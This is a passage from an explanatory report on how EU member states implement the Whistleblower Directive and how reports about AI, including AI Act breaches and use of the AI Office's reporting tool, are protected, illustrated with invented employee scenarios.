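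The agreement between the studies is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same national experts worked on the first two and both come from organisations that campaign for stronger protection. But the Commission had already found weaknesses in compensation, interim relief and the burden of proof from the legal texts alone.

### Three states compared

A large majority of member states protect reports on more than the Directive requires, though in different ways. Germany chose a single law with a wider scope, and told the Court that deciding on that scope was one reason for the delay. Hungary has two laws, as Just Access' *The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026) explains. An older one covers breaches of Hungarian law, and Act XXV of 2023 covers breaches of EU law. A Hungarian worker therefore has to know whether her employer has broken Hungarian or EU law to tell which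 statute protects her.

Just Access, a human rights organisation, illustrates the limits of the Hungarian rules with the case of Bence Szabó, a police investigator. In July 2025 he began to suspect that a child abuse inquiry was a cover for an intelligence agency's attempt to get into the computer systems of Tisza, then the main opposition party. His superiors dismissed or ignored his warnings. He went public in a video interview in March 2026, lost his job before he could resign, and became a suspect in a criminal case for abuse of office. Just Access argues that the Directive would not have covered him, because an abuse of state power is not in itself a breach of EU law. It adds that the Hungarian act conflicts with the Directive by not protecting disclosures to the media at all.

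The Directive lets member states decide whether to require recipients to accept anonymous reports, and about half of the national laws have rules on such reports. Most of these laws require at least the authorities to accept them. A few then deny the sender an acknowledgement or feedback, although the Commission insists that states requiring acceptance must treat anonymous reports like any others. In Germany, recipients still process anonymous reports, according to heise online's *Late whistleblower protection*. The article also reports that the maximum German fine for retaliation or for obstructing a report is €50,000, half of what the government had first planned.

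Slovenia concentrates its support in its anti-corruption commission, which gives reporting persons information, helps them claim protection against retaliation and also receives external reports, as described in Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije's *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*. A single body is easier to find, but a specialist regulator, such as Denmark's data protection agency, will probably understand an engineer's evidence better. Some other states offer no individual advice and only require information to be published on a website.

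### One channel for a whole corporate group

Article 8 lets only private firms with fewer than 250 workers share resources for internal reports. A few states went further and allowed a corporate group to run one channel for all its companies, whatever their size. The Commission considers this a mistake, because channels should be close and accessible to the people who might use them.

If the engineer's company of 300 people belonged to a group with headquarters abroad, it would need its own channel on the Commission's reading, even if the parent company already ran a good one. The Directive's wording supports this reading, since it places the duty on each legal entity and lets only those with up to 249 workers share resources. There are still good reasons for a central channel. A large headquarters can afford trained investigators, and in a subsidiary the person who receives reports may be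 close to the person accused. But a central team may not speak the worker's language or know her country's law, and she may not trust it if the order to break the rules came from headquarters. A group can offer a central channel in addition to the local ones, which addresses most of these worries but costs more.

It is less clear whether the Commission has enforced its reading. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor wrote in April 2026 that no enforcement over the content of national laws had yet followed the 2024 review. Yet there are references to an open case against Germany over group channels, numbered INFR(2024)0157, and the Monitor lists "EU enforcement" among the reasons Slovakia's government dropped its plan to abolish the national whistleblowing authority. The Monitor's statement is therefore too broad if taken literally, but it holds for court judgments, because all six concerned laws that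 states had failed to pass or complete on time. An open case may amount to no more than an exchange of letters, and it is uncertain how far the German one has gone.

Complaints and funding conditions may have done more than litigation to change national laws. Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have already amended theirs, and Nowers attributes several of the changes to feedback from the Commission or to conditions attached to EU recovery funds. A German campaign group, the Whistleblower Network, complained to the Commission in September 2023 that the new German law broke the Directive on twelve points.

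### The Commission's evaluation

Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the national laws are working and whether the Directive should cover more areas. The Commission missed that date. It opened a consultation in August 2025 and planned to finish its evaluation in the last quarter of 2026, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*. The evaluation was still in progress on 27 November 2026, when national experts met in Brussels to discuss preliminary findings from the study it will be based on, Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije reported.

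The best argument for a wider scope is that workers who discover wrongdoing, such as an employee who finds that her firm is cheating its own staff, may not know whether EU law covers it. Most member states have already extended their laws, so wider EU rules would change little for them and would help people in the others. But the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and Article 27 refers to further EU acts or areas, so even a broad revision might not have covered Szabó.

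The argument for lighter burdens is about cost. A firm with 60 workers must find someone impartial to handle reports, keep identities secret and meet the deadlines, perhaps for one report every few years. Germany told the Court that the duty to set up channels could have considerable economic effects on firms, and the evaluation will assess whether the Directive's benefits are proportionate to its costs. Transparency International found that authorities and firms process few formally recognised reports, which could support this argument but could equally mean that workers don't know about the channels or don't trust them. Nowers warns that in the current political climate "simplification" could weaken protection.

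The two demands conflict less than they seem to. Once a firm has a channel, accepting reports on more subjects costs it little, and may save staff time because they no longer have to separate breaches of EU law from breaches of national law. Exempting more firms from having a channel would be a bigger loss. Their workers could still report to an authority, but the Court rejected that substitute when Germany suggested it for municipal staff.

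## Which AI-related reports are protected

A report about AI can qualify for protection even though AI is not one of the ten areas that the Directive covers and the Annex does not list the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The report may concern a breach of another law that the Annex lists, such as data protection law. Since 2 August 2026, it may also concern an infringement of the AI Act itself, because Article 87 of that act extends the Directive to such reports. If the same facts breach both laws, it is usually safer to rely on the one listed in the Annex, because national whistleblower laws have covered it for years.

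### AI breaches that the Annex covers

The engineer who found patient records in her company's training data was reporting a data protection issue. The Directive covers such reports without any AI law and would have covered hers in 2022 as well. Much other AI wrongdoing also breaches laws that apply to any software.

| Subject | Entry in the Annex | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Part I.J: General Data Protection Regulation; Directive 2002/58/EC on electronic communications | A company trains a model on patient records without a legal basis |
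| Product safety | Part I.C: general product safety, vehicle approval, and the product laws listed in Annexes I and II to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 | A manufacturer falsifies the tests of a diagnostic tool |
| Consumer protection | Part I.I: several laws, including Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices | A shop's chatbot invents customer reviews |
| Network security | Part I.J: Directive (EU) 2016/1148, since replaced by Directive (EU) 2022/2555 | A cloud provider hides a serious intrusion into the servers that run its models |
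| Digital markets | Part I.J: Digital Markets Act, added in 2022 | A very large platform ranks its own AI assistant above its rivals' |

The product entry is the widest because it covers the laws on the market surveillance regulation's two lists, including the one on medical devices. Those lists appear not to include the AI Act, which the Annex would otherwise cover indirectly. The AI Act's full title names nine laws that it amends, and the market surveillance regulation is not among them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which changed the AI Act in July 2026, did not amend the market surveillance regulation either.

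The Annex does not seem to have gained a direct entry for the AI Act since December 2024 either. Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), still cites a June 2024 directive as the latest amendment to the Whistleblower Directive.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive covered the AI Act all along because the AI Act is a product safety law. The AI Act does work like one, and market surveillance authorities enforce it. But the Directive's Annex refers only to the product laws on particular lists, and Article 87 of the AI Act would have been largely unnecessary if the Directive already covered it.

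The Directive's internal market clause, which does not depend on the Annex, offers a somewhat better argument for protecting reports of AI Act breaches, since the EU adopted the Act partly to make the internal market work. But the EU adopted many of the laws in the Annex for the same reason, and listing them would have been unnecessary if that reason were enough.

### Article 87 and national law

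Article 87 consists of one sentence, which provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of those who report them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*).

The AI Act binds companies directly, but under the Court of Justice's case law a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. A worker dismissed by a private company therefore needs to rely on a national law. If that law lists the EU acts it covers and omits the AI Act, the employer can argue that the law does not cover her report.

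She could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation and so extends the national law without any action by parliament. Judges must also read national law in line with EU law as far as the national wording allows. No court seems to have decided the point, and a closed list leaves little room for interpretation. A civil servant would have an easier case, because people can invoke a sufficiently clear directive against the state.

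Germany uses such a list. A law of 22 July 2026 added breaches of provisions of the AI Act ("Verstöße gegen Vorschriften der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689") to section 2(1) of the whistleblower act as a new number 10. The law appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July and took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 began to apply. The law's rules on fines refer to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024. The whistleblower entry has no such date, which suggests that it also covers later additions, such as the new ban on apps that produce fake nude images of real people.

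German workers still have to choose the right office for their report. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, now supervises most AI systems and runs a central complaints desk for breaches of the AI Act. But the July law did not make it a reporting channel under the whistleblower act, and the general federal channel is at the Federal Office of Justice. An employee's ordinary complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur might therefore not count as a protected report.

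Ireland did not need a new entry, because its Protected Disclosures Act covers failures to comply with almost any legal obligation. It was less clear who would receive reports on AI. According to Koivula and Koch's mid-2025 guide to the Directive and the AI Act, Ireland had not yet designated a regulator for them. The obvious alternative was the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who also accepts external reports.

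### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. It opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to providers of these models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The AI Office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

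The AI systems that the AI Office supervises include, with some exceptions, those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms and search engines. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* adds that reports may concern deployers (organisations that use an AI system) if the AI Office supervises them directly.

According to AIWI, the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back within three months, or six at most. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives seven working days for the confirmation and fourteen for telling the whistleblower whether the AI Office is competent to handle the report. These deadlines roughly match those for national authorities. Three designated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing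 identifying details with third parties. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies, considers the framework promising but says it cannot verify how the framework works in practice.

For the first eight months of the Commission's whistleblower tool, people could use it to report breaches of the AI Act, but Article 87 did not yet apply. They could rely on the Directive with confidence only if the same facts also breached a law listed in the Directive's Annex. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes a Commission warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement had no protection from retaliation before August 2026.

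The gap could still affect some of them. Suppose an employee used the tool in March 2026 and her employer identified and dismissed her in October. Her protection under Article 6 depends on what she had reasonable grounds to believe when she reported, and in March AI Act infringements were probably outside the Directive's scope. Resubmitting the report after 2 August would have been a sensible precaution.

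Since Article 87 began to apply, an employee who reports an AI Act infringement directly to the AI Office can be protected, because Article 6(4) of the Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities. But the AI Office cannot reinstate her if she is dismissed, so she would still have to sue in a national court under national law. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case on. They wrote before the AI Office's reporting tool existed, but their advice still makes sense in a state that transposed Article 6(4) badly.

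### Which AI Act duties apply now

Article 87 protects reports of infringements, so it matters which duties are in force. The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most other provisions followed on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office and national authorities began enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

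The main exception concerns high-risk AI systems, which face the AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for these systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys, according to the National Law Review.

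The four reports below are invented, and all of them date from December 2026.

### Emotion recognition at work

A team leader at a Hamburg call centre discovers that new software scores how irritated each employee sounds, and that managers use the scores in appraisals. The AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the call centre is probably breaking a rule that already applies.

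She is well protected. Article 87 of the AI Act covers her report, the German whistleblower act now lists the AI Act, and data protection law also applies because the recordings are of identifiable employees. The call centre may reply that the software measures "speech quality", or that it detects exhaustion for safety reasons. Even if a court agreed, she would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds for her belief.

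If she reports outside the company, she should go to the Federal Office of Justice. The AI Office might supervise the software's maker if the maker built the product on its own general-purpose model, but national authorities still supervise a separate company that only uses the software.

### Weak security at a model developer

A security engineer in Dublin works for the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The AI Act reserves this category for models that could cause large-scale harm, and presumes that it includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The engineer finds that outside contractors can copy without approval the model's weights, which are the numbers needed to run it.

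Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as their example of what an employee could safely report once Article 87 applied. An employee covered by Irish law can report through the AI Office's tool and rely on that law if her employer retaliates.

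If the model was already on the market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so poor security around it may not yet be an infringement. It is also unclear how much security is "adequate". If the same weakness exposes users' conversations, she should report that too, because data protection law already requires companies to keep personal data secure, whatever the model's age.

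### A recruitment system without risk management

A large retailer has built software that ranks job applicants and uses it for its own hiring. An analyst there learns that nobody has assessed whether the software treats applicants unfairly. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the AI Act, but the Act will require a risk management system only from 2 December 2027, so the retailer is not currently infringing that duty.

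The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so the analyst might argue that she is reporting a future breach. This would be hard to show a year before the deadline. There may also be no future breach, because a system lawfully in use before the deadline can stay in use without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

Her belief that the duty already applied would not necessarily help her either. This mistake could be reasonable for a recruiter who had read that the AI Act took effect in August 2026, but probably not for a company lawyer.

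Data protection law gives her a much better basis. It requires an impact assessment before an employer uses automated evaluation to make decisions that significantly affect people, and it restricts fully automated decisions. The Annex covers her if she reports that the retailer skipped the assessment, but she may have no protection if she reports only that it lacks the risk management required by the AI Act, although the facts are the same. Evidence that the software marks down women would not by itself protect her, because EU law against discrimination at work falls outside the Directive's ten areas.

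### A dangerous model inside the company

A researcher in Paris works for a company that has trained a powerful model but not released it. Colleagues use it every day to write code. Tests suggest that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and managers have removed the limits on who may use it.

It is doubtful whether any AI Act duty applies. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended act, shows that Article 2(8) still excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Daily use by staff looks like more than research, and the AI Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. But that definition concerns AI systems, not the models covered by Article 55. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties for general-purpose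 models if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

The researcher's best argument is therefore that the model is not purely internal. If it writes much of the code in a product that the company sells, it may be essential to that product. Koivula and Koch considered it unclear whether the Directive would cover risks that arise only from internal use, and the 2026 amendments don't clearly settle the question. It helps that she works in France, where the whistleblower law also covers threats to the public interest that break no rule.

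### Dangers that break no law

The researcher's case shows a general weakness of the Directive. It protects people who report breaches, but the most serious AI risks may be ones that no law yet addresses.

The Directive helps whistleblowers somewhat by defining a breach broadly and protecting people who make reasonable mistakes. Protection for mistakes may be especially useful with AI, because the AI Act is new and courts have had little chance to interpret it.

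The part of the definition about defeating a rule's purpose is narrow, because Article 5 of the Directive refers to the purpose of the rules in an act, which is narrower than the act's general aims. The AI Act's general aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and almost any dangerous model threatens them. A report should qualify if, for example, a company evaded Article 55 of the AI Act by calling a model "internal" while customers used it through another product. Risky research that the AI Act deliberately leaves alone does not defeat the purpose of its rules.

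The objection is therefore largely right about the Directive, but not about every national law. Irish law, for example, also covers dangers to people's health or safety. The European Convention on Human Rights can also protect the disclosure of lawful conduct, but Halet's case shows that obtaining this protection can take a long time.

The AI Office makes the problem worse by inviting information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. An employee could accept that invitation in good faith and send a report that the Directive does not protect.

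The EU's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI partly fills this gap. Under Measure 8.3, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture around models with systemic risk. One example is not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds to believe it, even if they do not identify a breach. Another is reminding staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year. But these are only examples, and the code does not bind companies that have not signed it. The EU itself describes such codes as having limited legal effect, so a dismissed worker probably could not win a case on Measure 8.3 alone.

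### Staff employed outside the EU

A Californian company that offers its model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, but its Californian staff are not necessarily protected by the Directive. Article 4 of the Directive does not say where a person must work. Koivula and Koch think it protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship, whatever their citizenship. In their view, the Directive protects an engineer in Paris with a Californian contract, and one in California with a contract under the law of a member state.

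The engineer in Paris has the stronger case. Under EU rules on which country's law applies, an employer cannot use a foreign contract to remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee normally works. The engineer in California is less secure even with an Irish contract, because an American court might not apply Irish rules on the burden of proof, and the Irish whistleblower law might not cover work done abroad.

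An employee with an ordinary American contract is almost certainly not protected. AIWI advises that a California-based employee may use the AI Office's tool but will not receive EU protection against retaliation. She might qualify under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure.

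Several of the leading AI developers are American, so the Directive does not protect many of the people best placed to report weak security or a dangerous unreleased model. They depend mainly on the tool's anonymity, which may not help if only a few colleagues could have known what they reported.
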